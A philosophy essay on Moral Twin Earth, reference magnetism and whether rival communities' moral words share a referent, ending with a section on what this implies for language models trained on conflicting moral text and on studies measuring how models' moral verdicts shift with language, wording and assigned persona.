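David Plunkett and Tim Sundell proposed in 2013 that many disputes are really about how to use a word. One of their examples, from Peter Ludlow, is an argument about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Both sides know how fast he ran, but one uses "athlete" only for humans and the other doesn't, so each may speak truly in their own sense. They still have something to argue about, because calling someone an athlete honours them, and the two sides disagree about who should get that honour.

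Similarly, people on Earth and Moral Twin Earth could be arguing about which acts should have the label that guides conduct and blame. In the original story they don't seem to be. As Elliott and Isserow describe the case, Sonya doesn't much care which sounds people on Outworld attach to which meanings. She cares that Kano doesn't recognise how important it is to give to charity. Plunkett and Sundell can reply that speakers needn't realise they are arguing about a word. This is plausible for "athlete", where people readily accept that the question was partly about the word. Someone who says that slavery is wrong would probably deny this about "wrong", even after thinking about it.

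### Are intuitions about invented languages evidence?

The case for coreference starts from an intuition that people on Earth and Moral Twin Earth disagree. Janice Dowell argued in 2016 that this intuition is weak evidence. English speakers' judgements are evidence about what English words mean because the speakers know how to use those words, but nobody knows how to use the words of Moral Twin Earth, since its language doesn't exist.

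Putnam's case avoids the same objection because we can restate it as a question about our own word by asking whether a glass of XYZ would be water. This is harder to do with Moral Twin Earth. We can ask whether the acts that people there call "good" really are good, but we would learn about our word, not theirs.

A realist could reply that translators routinely match words across languages using the kind of information that Horgan and Timmons supply. But translators can check their guesses with bilingual speakers. So Dowell's argument casts more doubt on intuitions about distant planets than on the judgement that abolitionists disagreed with slaveholders, who often shared their language.

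Merli has another reason to distrust the intuition. We have to assume that the two planets would still differ after all possible moral reflection. By then, people on Earth would have considered the arguments for the universal-law theory and rejected them. Merli thinks that these better-informed thinkers would deny that the Twin Earthlings mean the same thing by "right", and that we should defer to them. The two planets seem to us to share a subject partly because our own moral thinking is unfinished, and both theories capture something we believe.

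This is too quick about what the better-informed thinkers would conclude. Many utilitarians have studied Kant's ethics closely and rejected it, but they think Kantians are wrong about morality, not talking about something else. Perhaps this is because Kantians are members of the same community. But it at least shows that someone can reject a moral theory completely without reinterpreting the words of the people who hold it.

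### A shared subject without magnets

Joshua Gert agrees that people on both planets are talking about the same thing, but explains this without eliteness. *Neopragmatism as a solution to Twin Earth problems* extends to all language the kind of expressivism that Gibbard and Simon Blackburn defended for moral words. Roughly, a neopragmatist explains a word by what people do with it rather than by its relation to a property. People use "red" to group things by how they look, so a community that groups them differently has a different word. But people use "immoral" to regulate conduct, and another community can use a word for the same purpose while condemning different acts.

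If that is enough to translate the other community's word as "immoral", then we can say that the word refers to immorality. Gert has a deflationary view of reference, on which there is little more to reference than truisms like "'Immoral' refers to immorality". On such a view, no magnet is needed to connect a word's use to its reference.

Gert can't define conflict between beliefs by saying that they can't both be true, because a neopragmatist explains truth in terms of use. Instead he refers to Huw Price's suggestion that beliefs conflict when, other things being equal, they would lead us to make different choices. This is helpful as a quick gloss, but it needs more work. Believing that a film is very long and believing that it is very funny can lead to different choices about whether to see it, but both beliefs can be true.

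This is unlikely to satisfy realists, who wanted the nature of rightness to help explain why people with terrible moral codes are talking about rightness. Gert's account explains this entirely by how people use the word, and the explanation would be just as good if no moral property were more elite than any other.

### The all-things-considered "ought"

A realist can accept several of these proposals for "wrong" and "obligatory" and still insist on coreference for the all-things-considered "ought", the word people use for their verdict after weighing morality, prudence and everything else. The proposals work less well for this "ought" because they tend to explain disagreements about other words by relying on it, or on something close to it.

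If "ought" referred to different properties in the two communities, arguing about which concept to use wouldn't help much. The Earthling would say we ought to use her concept, the Twin Earthling would say we ought to use his, and both could be speaking truly again. Elliott and Isserow could no longer appeal to the shared beliefs about reasons and would have to look for a conflict over non-normative matters. Merli's proposal would still work, but only because he is an expressivist about this "ought". A realist who thinks there are facts about what to do can't accept it.

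There also seem to be reasons to want stable reference that don't depend on disagreement between people. In *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, Sinhababu describes someone who recognises that her moral beliefs don't match the facts that fix their content according to a causal theory, but keeps them anyway. If the theory were correct, she should give them up, but she doesn't seem to be making a mistake. Conflict between people's plans can't explain this, since only one person is involved.

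The case may be awkward for magnetists too. Suppose she learns that the most elite property near her use of "ought" permits cruelty whenever it is convenient. She might well keep believing that she ought not to be cruel. The magnetist would have to say that she now has good evidence against her belief, which sounds no better than what the causal theorist says.

### Which "ought" to use

Suppose that even "ought" refers to different properties in the two societies. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, calls two normative concepts conflicting alternatives if they have the same normative role but ascribe different properties. If "ought\*" is the other society's word, it could be that I ought to tell the truth but ought\* to lie. If I ask which concept to follow, the answer will favour ours when given in our words and theirs when given in their words, as happened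 with "really right". Eklund, borrowing a phrase from McPherson, calls this an "alarming symmetry".

Eklund thinks this is a problem for ardent realists but not for "mere" realists. A mere realist believes only that there are objective facts about what we ought to do, and can accept that there are also objective facts about what we ought\* to do. An ardent realist needs reality to privilege our concept or theirs in some sense. But if "privileged" is a normative word, our concept is privileged and theirs is privileged\*. If it is a descriptive word, like "elite", it doesn't seem to capture what someone is asking when she wonders which concept should guide her.

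An ardent realist can avoid the question by showing that no two concepts with the same role could differ in reference. Eklund calls this the metasemantic strategy, and magnetism is one way to attempt it. But it is not enough for the pull to work in most societies. Eklund observes that the problem matters only if the concepts conflict extensively, and a moderate pull removes the smaller conflicts and leaves the extensive ones. It fails in the societies whose use fits our property worst, and these will often be the ones whose members do things we find abhorrent.

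Eklund doubts that expressivism would help the ardent realist either. Everyone who deliberates may have a "last ought", but it doesn't follow that all of these "oughts" refer to the same thing. He is more sympathetic to the idea that the question of what to do calls for a decision rather than a belief. On this view, we can still ask which "ought" to follow once all the facts are in, but no further fact would make an answer correct.

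### When both communities have knowledge

Timothy Williamson discusses a similar situation in *Good as Usual* (2025), in reply to an argument of Sharon Street's. Two groups use "good" for different properties, and no standard independent of everyone's attitudes determines whose use is better. Williamson asks why this should rule out both groups expressing mind-independent truths. On his view, each group can know what is good in its own sense, just as two groups of scientists could each know truths about different kinds.

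Clarke-Doane agrees with nearly all of this, but thinks it leaves out what people wanted from moral realism. Suppose killing one person to save five is "good" in one group's sense but not in the other's. Even if everyone knew all the facts about both properties, the two groups would still act differently. Clarke-Doane grants that we really ought to kill the one, in whatever sense of "ought" we like, and that we ought to be guided by what we ought to do. But the other group can say the corresponding things in its own terms.

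Williamson could reply that there is no gap here, because to know what one ought to do is to have settled what to do. Clarke-Doane answers with a dilemma. If "settles" describes a factual relation, the other group has a corresponding relation, and we can ask which relation to go by. If it expresses a practical commitment, the commitment is what ends the deliberation, as non-cognitivists claim. Denying that the other group's properties exist wouldn't help, because we could still wonder whether to be guided by the one normative property left.

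The argument seems to succeed against anyone who thinks a fact could by itself settle what to do. But it gives realists no special reason to want coreference, since a shared "ought" would also leave open what to do. A realist could therefore accept Clarke-Doane's conclusion and take it to be about the difference between knowing and deciding.

Clarke-Doane also suggests that we may not need normative knowledge to decide what to do. Someone who sees a child drowning needs to know that he is drowning and that she can help, but perhaps not that helping would be good. This is convincing about the child but less so about killing one person to save five, where people often know all the ordinary facts and still want to know what is right.

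If reference differs, we mainly lose the ability to say that the other society has false beliefs about what people ought to do. We also lose some evidence. If a planet full of careful people thinks it wrong to kill one to save five, and "wrong" means the same there as here, that is a reason to reconsider our own view. If their word refers to something else, their judgements are no more evidence against ours than a French court's ruling is evidence about English law. A realist who cares about learning from other societies therefore has a reason to want coreference even with those she doesn't need to condemn.

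### How much override does a realist still need?

A realist who accepts Elliott and Isserow's argument about narrowly moral words hardly needs reference magnetism to override divergent usage of them. "Wrong" could refer to a different property in each society, and the societies would still disagree about what people have reason to do. If Dowell is also right, the realist can ignore cases about invented planets and explain only disagreements with societies whose words somebody has actually learned to use.

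Reference magnetism may override more divergence in moral usage for "ought" than for "right", because people also use the all-things-considered "ought" for many decisions that have little to do with morality, such as when to sow wheat or whether to take a coat. Even the inverted society, whose members think it right to torture strangers, would agree with us about most of these decisions, since its members would not survive long otherwise.

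In the earlier calculation for that society, rightness fitted 0.15 of people's moral judgements and the inverted property fitted 0.90. Suppose that what people really ought to do fits those moral judgements equally badly, but fits 0.95 of the everyday ones, and that the rival fits 0.95 of them too. Suppose also that the gap in eliteness is 0.6, as before. The weight needed for "ought" to refer to what people really ought to do then depends on how many of the judgements are moral:

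| Share of "ought" judgements that are moral | Loss of fit | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.15 | above 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.30 | above 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.45 | above 0.75 |

For "right", the inverted society required a weight above 1.25, which "jade" ruled out. If moral matters make up only a fifth of what people use "ought" for, a weight of 0.4 is enough, and "gold", "jade" and "red" all allow it. If the share is 40%, the required weight exceeds the stricter limit from "red". These numbers are invented like the others, and nobody knows how to measure the share. A demanding moral theory would also raise the share, because it would turn many everyday choices into moral ones.

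The inverts' everyday judgements also suggest that the rival property is less elite than it seemed. The inverts don't think that they ought to sow wheat at the worst possible time, so their "ought" doesn't fit the property of being the worst available option. It fits something like being the best option when only oneself is affected and the worst option otherwise, which is plausibly much less elite than being what one ought to do. This matters because being the worst option looked about as elite as being the best, which threatened to leave eliteness unable to pull the reference of "right" towards rightness.

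Egoists are a harder case for "ought" than they were for "wrong". Prudence fits both nearly all the everyday judgements and the egoists' verdicts about how to treat other people. If prudence is also as elite as what people really ought to do, reference magnetism will not make the egoists' "ought" refer to the same property as ours. The realist must then either hold that the word's practical role fixes its reference or accept that she and the egoists conflict only over what to do.

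## What does this mean for an AI trained on conflicting moral talk?

Language models learn to write by predicting a vast amount of human text, word by word. That text includes sermons, philosophy papers, old defences of slavery and arguments about housework, and its writers apply "right" and "wrong" to very different acts. A model therefore learns its moral words from something like the speakers of Earth and Moral Twin Earth at once.

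This discussion assumes that a model's moral words refer to whatever they referred to for the people who wrote its training text, which philosophers dispute. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) make the case for this in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They imagine a student, Luke, whose only belief about the mathematician Peano is that he proved arithmetic incomplete, when in fact Gödel did. If Luke texts the claim to a friend, he has still said something about Peano, because his use of the name goes back through other speakers to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would have said nothing. A model trained on Luke's sentence seems more like Luke than like the ants, because its input also has a history of use. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, defends a similar view.

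*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that, according to Saul Kripke, a speaker who borrows a word's referent must intend to defer to the people she got the word from. Mandelkern and Linzen think an implicit intention, like a small child's, would be enough, and leave open whether models have one. Their examples are names and words like "water" and "elm", so extending the argument to "right" is a further step.

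In a footnote, they accept that a model may belong to many speech communities, which might make its reference quite indeterminate. For moral words, the severity of this problem depends on how strong reference magnetism is.

### One subject or several

If eligibility overrides a lot of misuse, the training text contains rival opinions about one thing, rightness. If it overrides little, the text uses the same moral words for different things, just as people use "football" for different games. If people in Manchester say a football game lasts 90 minutes and people in Dallas say 60, the average, 75, isn't the length of either game. If they had all been guessing the length of the same film, the average might have been a good estimate.

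Pooling moral judgements makes sense only if they are like the guesses about the film. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) fits a statistical model to more than 250,000 labels that people gave to texts, saying which moral values each text expresses. The model assumes that every text has a hidden correct label, and it estimates those labels and each annotator's reliability together. An annotator who often departs from the estimated labels therefore counts as unreliable, even if she does so because she means something else by the categories. The assumption that there is a correct label is fairly safe when annotators are sorting texts into shared categories like "care" and "fairness", but much less safe when they are saying which acts are wrong.

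Other researchers reject the assumption or avoid it. *Are You the A-hole?* (2026) criticises majority voting on moral questions for treating disagreement as noise, and proposes combining people's reasons instead. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) uses majority labels only as a point of comparison, "not as moral ground truth". *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) describes a classifier with a separate component for each annotator, which predicted individual judgements better, and concludes that disagreement is something a model can learn, not just noise.

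The annotators could still have been talking about the same things. A community that calls pyrite "gold" is just as predictable as one that doesn't, and it may still be wrong about gold. Averaging the annotators' predictions made the results noisier, but the paper attributes this partly to how few texts the same people had labelled, which has nothing to do with meaning.

### Three communities in one body of text

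Suppose three communities supply 50%, 30% and 20% of a model's training text. Here is how well two candidate referents of "right" fit each community's use, with invented numbers:

| | First (50%) | Second (30%) | Third (20%) | All the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightness | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| First community's favoured property | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Loss of fit if "right" refers to rightness | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.04 |

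The last column weights each community by its share of the text, so rightness scores

$$0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.3 \times 0.60 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.68.$$

The pull towards rightness has to exceed 0.15 in the first community alone, but only 0.04 in the pooled text. If rightness is more elite by 0.6, as in the earlier examples, the weight on eliteness has to be above 0.25 for the first community and above about 0.07 for the pooled text. The pooled text requires less pull because usage in the other two communities doesn't support the first community's peculiar judgements.

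This depends on how much of the training text each community supplied. If each supplied a third, the two properties would fit equally well and eligibility would only have to break a tie. If the first community supplied 80% and the others 12% and 8%, the gap in fit would be about 0.11. It is odd that what a word means should depend so much on how much each community publishes. Developers often delete duplicate pages from their training data, and on this calculation that could change what the model's word "right" refers to.

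A worse problem is that the pooled calculation can imply that the model's word refers to rightness even when nobody who wrote the text was referring to it. Suppose that the second and third communities also have favoured properties of their own, which fit their own use at 0.95 but fit other people's badly. Taken separately, the communities then need pulls above 0.15, 0.35 and 0.45 to be talking about rightness. A pull of 0.10 is too weak for any of them, but it exceeds the 0.04 needed in the pooled calculation. The model can't have inherited this reference, just as Luke's "Peano" couldn't refer to Peano if no earlier speaker's had.

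So the figure of 0.04 applies only if the three communities form a single one whose members defer to each other about "right", and then it applies to the people as well as to the model. Writers who argue with each other in the same language, as abolitionists and slaveholders did, plausibly form one community. If the communities are separate, the model has learned three words with the same spelling, and the surrounding text determines which one it is using. With a pull of 0.24, the lowest that "gold" allowed, one of these words would refer to rightness and the other two to something else. With a pull of 0.48, the highest that "jade" allowed, all three would refer to rightness.

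Even if all three communities are talking about the same thing, pooling their judgments isn't guaranteed to help. Suppose the pull is strong enough that they are all talking about rightness, which makes their judgments correct in 80%, 60% and 50% of cases. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is correct 70% of the time, less often than the first community alone. But nobody would know which community was the most accurate without some independent way of checking.

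### What training rewards

Training adjusts a model until its predictions match what people wrote. A model that is good at continuing the first community's text will therefore reproduce that community's judgements, of which 95% are true of the local property and 80% are true of rightness. Correcting the 20% that are false of rightness would make the model's predictions worse, and eliteness isn't part of the training score.

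If reference magnetism overrides the divergent usage, that fifth is false, but the model will produce the same sentences as it would if "right" referred to the local property. Mandelkern and Linzen make a similar point about facts in general. A model could be totally incompetent about a subject and still refer to it, as Luke refers to Peano.

Developers usually train a model further, for example by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. This changes whose judgements the model learns to match, but the raters' judgements are also usage. If reference magnetism overrides our own usage, a model that perfectly matched the most careful human judges would share their mistakes. Even if the model's mistaken judgements count as false, somebody still has to show this and train the model on the result.

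A model's conduct is even less closely tied to what its moral words refer to. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tests models on a 2024 scenario about insider trading. It changes details such as the company's name, the stock, the software tools' names and the wording of the messages, but keeps the decision and its trade-offs the same. DeepSeek V3.1's choices varied by 70.7 percentage points between variants, and Mistral Small 3.2's by 71.3, with 300 runs for each model and variant. The biggest shifts came from rewording the messages and renaming the tools. Renaming a tool clearly doesn't change what "wrong" refers to, even when it changes a model's choices.

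Steady behaviour is also hard to interpret. According to the paper, models that consistently refuse to trade may have a robust moral disposition, or their training may have taught them to recognise this published scenario.

### Simplicity bias

A realist might hope that learning has a built-in preference that plays the same role as eligibility. Neural networks seem to favour simple functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports an experiment on small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The researchers set the connection weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. With a suitable spread of starting weights, the probability of getting a given function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ measures the function's complexity. Since the number of functions grows roughly as $2^K$, the two effects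 nearly cancelled, and a random network was about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. If every function had been equally likely, nearly all the networks would have computed complex ones. But when the starting weights were eight times as spread out, the networks strongly favoured complex functions.

An even closer parallel comes from the older theory of machine learning. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe a rule that picks the model with the lowest sum of its error rate on the data and a penalty for the complexity of its model class. If we replace low error with fit and a low penalty with eligibility, this rule is very nearly the toy theory.

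A learner's preference for simplicity applies to ways of predicting what people will write, not to the properties their words refer to. For the three communities, a fairly simple way to predict the text is to work out which community a passage comes from and then apply that community's moral code. The preference for simplicity therefore doesn't favour rightness over the three local properties.

The strength of the preference also changes. In the older theory, the penalty for complexity shrinks as the data grow, because a complex model is less likely to fit a large sample by luck. The magnetist's pull stays the same however much people talk. A learner might treat a few odd judgements as noise, much as we discount the farmer who calls a cow a horse in fog. It won't do this with a mistake that a community repeats in a million sentences, which is the kind the realist needs to override.

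Deep networks can often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new cases. Many researchers explain this by saying that training tends to find a simple model among those that fit perfectly. Applied to reference, this preference for simplicity is a tiebreaker, so it can't help with Moral Twin Earth. Sterkenburg and colleagues also argue that the explanation is incomplete. Older learning theory has theorems linking the simplicity of a whole class of models to good predictions, but no such theorem for the simplicity of a single model. Calling the property "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle.

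Learners also don't all share one standard of simplicity. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so has some simplicity bias or other. Such a bias resembles the parochial version of eligibility, not the objective kind that realists want.

### Natural abstraction

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a more promising substitute, the natural abstraction hypothesis. On this hypothesis, many kinds of mind would converge on roughly the same abstract concepts, including most human ones, because these concepts summarise the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it.

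Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result of this kind. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about what they can observe, but may explain it with different hidden variables. Alice's variable is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- Once she knows its value, one observation tells her nothing more about another.
- She could work out its value from any one of the observations alone.

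The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. An observer can measure it in any corner of the container and, once they know it, can learn nothing more about one corner from the positions of the molecules in another.

The proof is short. Bob's variable must also account for everything the observations have in common. That includes Alice's variable, because she can read it off any one of them. So Bob's variable must contain the information in hers, whatever concepts he uses. Wentworth and Lorell show that only natural variables have this guarantee, and that an approximate version holds if the conditions are only approximately met. They also note that a natural variable doesn't always exist.

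The theorem guarantees that Alice and Bob can translate a concept, but not that a given word expresses it. An Earthling and a Twin Earthling could both have a concept of producing the most happiness and a concept of passing the universal-law test, and each could understand the other's perfectly. That wouldn't settle whether "good" refers to producing the most happiness or to passing the test, which is the question eligibility was meant to answer. Whether a variable is natural also depends on the circumstances, whereas eliteness isn't supposed to vary. For example, the gas has no single temperature while one end is being heated.

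Natural abstraction might even work against the realist here. A community's moral code is close to a natural variable for the text its members write. A reader could work out the code from any long enough sample, and it explains much of what the samples have in common. So we could expect a model trained on the mixed text to learn the three codes. It would also learn something close to rightness if rightness influences what people write, as Boyd thinks it does. If rightness causes nothing, as non-naturalists hold, eligibility could still make it the referent of "right", but nothing in the text would lead a model to it, except perhaps through natural properties that accompany it.

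### Measurements of how models' judgements vary

Several studies measure how models' moral judgements change with language, wording or an assigned character. They measure use, which is one of the two things the magnetist needs to determine reference, though none of them set out to measure reference itself.

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in six languages on four sets of moral questions. For one set, speakers of each language gave their own answers, and the majority answer was the standard. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with that standard, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The reasons one of the models gave varied less than you might expect from these scores. Another model, used as a judge, classified them as mainly utilitarian in every language except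 Hindi, where they were mainly about duties.

The scores don't show that the models' Hindi word for "right" fails to refer to what Hindi speakers are talking about. They would look the same if the word did refer to it and the models were usually wrong, or if the models were simply worse at Hindi. Such comparisons also mix the effect of the language a dilemma is written in with the effect of the language a model reasons in. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) separated the two in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* by giving models dilemmas in English or Chinese and telling them to write out their reasoning in the same language or the other one. The language of the reasoning accounted for about twice as much of the variation as the language of the dilemma. If a bilingual judge reached different verdicts depending on which language she took notes in, we would call her unreliable before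 we decided that she was talking about something different in each language.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, varied the wording. They took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had another model rewrite them without changing the underlying conflict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that the conflict was intact in all of them. Four models, all since superseded, then decided who was at fault, giving 129,156 judgements. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is about what the models' own inconsistency would produce. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%. The way the question was put mattered most. Across three versions of the instructions, a model gave the same verdict on a case only 35.7% of the time.

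These figures put a rough ceiling on fit. Whether someone was at fault doesn't depend on who tells the story, so when a model changes its verdict after a retelling, at least one of the two verdicts is false. If 24.3% of verdicts change, then no property that is independent of the telling can fit the original and retold verdicts together better than about 0.88. A property that did depend on the telling could fit better, but it would be so gerrymandered that a modest pull from reference magnetism would override it. Lewis also counted only stable dispositions as use, so if a model's verdicts are this unstable, what its words refer to depends mostly on how the people it learned from use them.

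Playing a character produces a different kind of variation in a model's moral answers. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) told 15 models to play each of 100 characters and answer 30 questions from a standard moral psychology questionnaire, ten times per question, with ratings from 0 to 5. Changing the character typically moved a model's average rating by 0.66 to 1.04 points, depending on the model. Models differed much more in how consistently they answered as the same character, and the most consistent was about 33 times as consistent as the least. Consistency depended mostly on which company had made the model, so Costa and colleagues attribute it to the later stages of training, where companies differ most. They think susceptibility to characters comes from the initial training on text. That is a reasonable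 guess from the pattern, but they didn't train any models to test it.

An actor who plays a villain and says "It was right to kill him" is using "right" in our sense but needn't believe the sentence. If a model playing a character is like that actor, the study shows that a model can imitate many moral codes, as one would expect after training on text that contains them. It doesn't show whether those codes are about the same subject.

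A more direct test would show a model its own conflicting moral verdicts, such as a yes in English and a no in Hindi, and see whether it treats them as a contradiction and withdraws one. When two people give different answers about how long football lasts and then realise they mean different games, neither needs to withdraw their answer. The model would presumably have learned how to handle such conflicts from people, so the result would mostly be indirect evidence about those people. But if the model's moral words inherit their referents from people's use of them, that is the right kind of evidence to look for.
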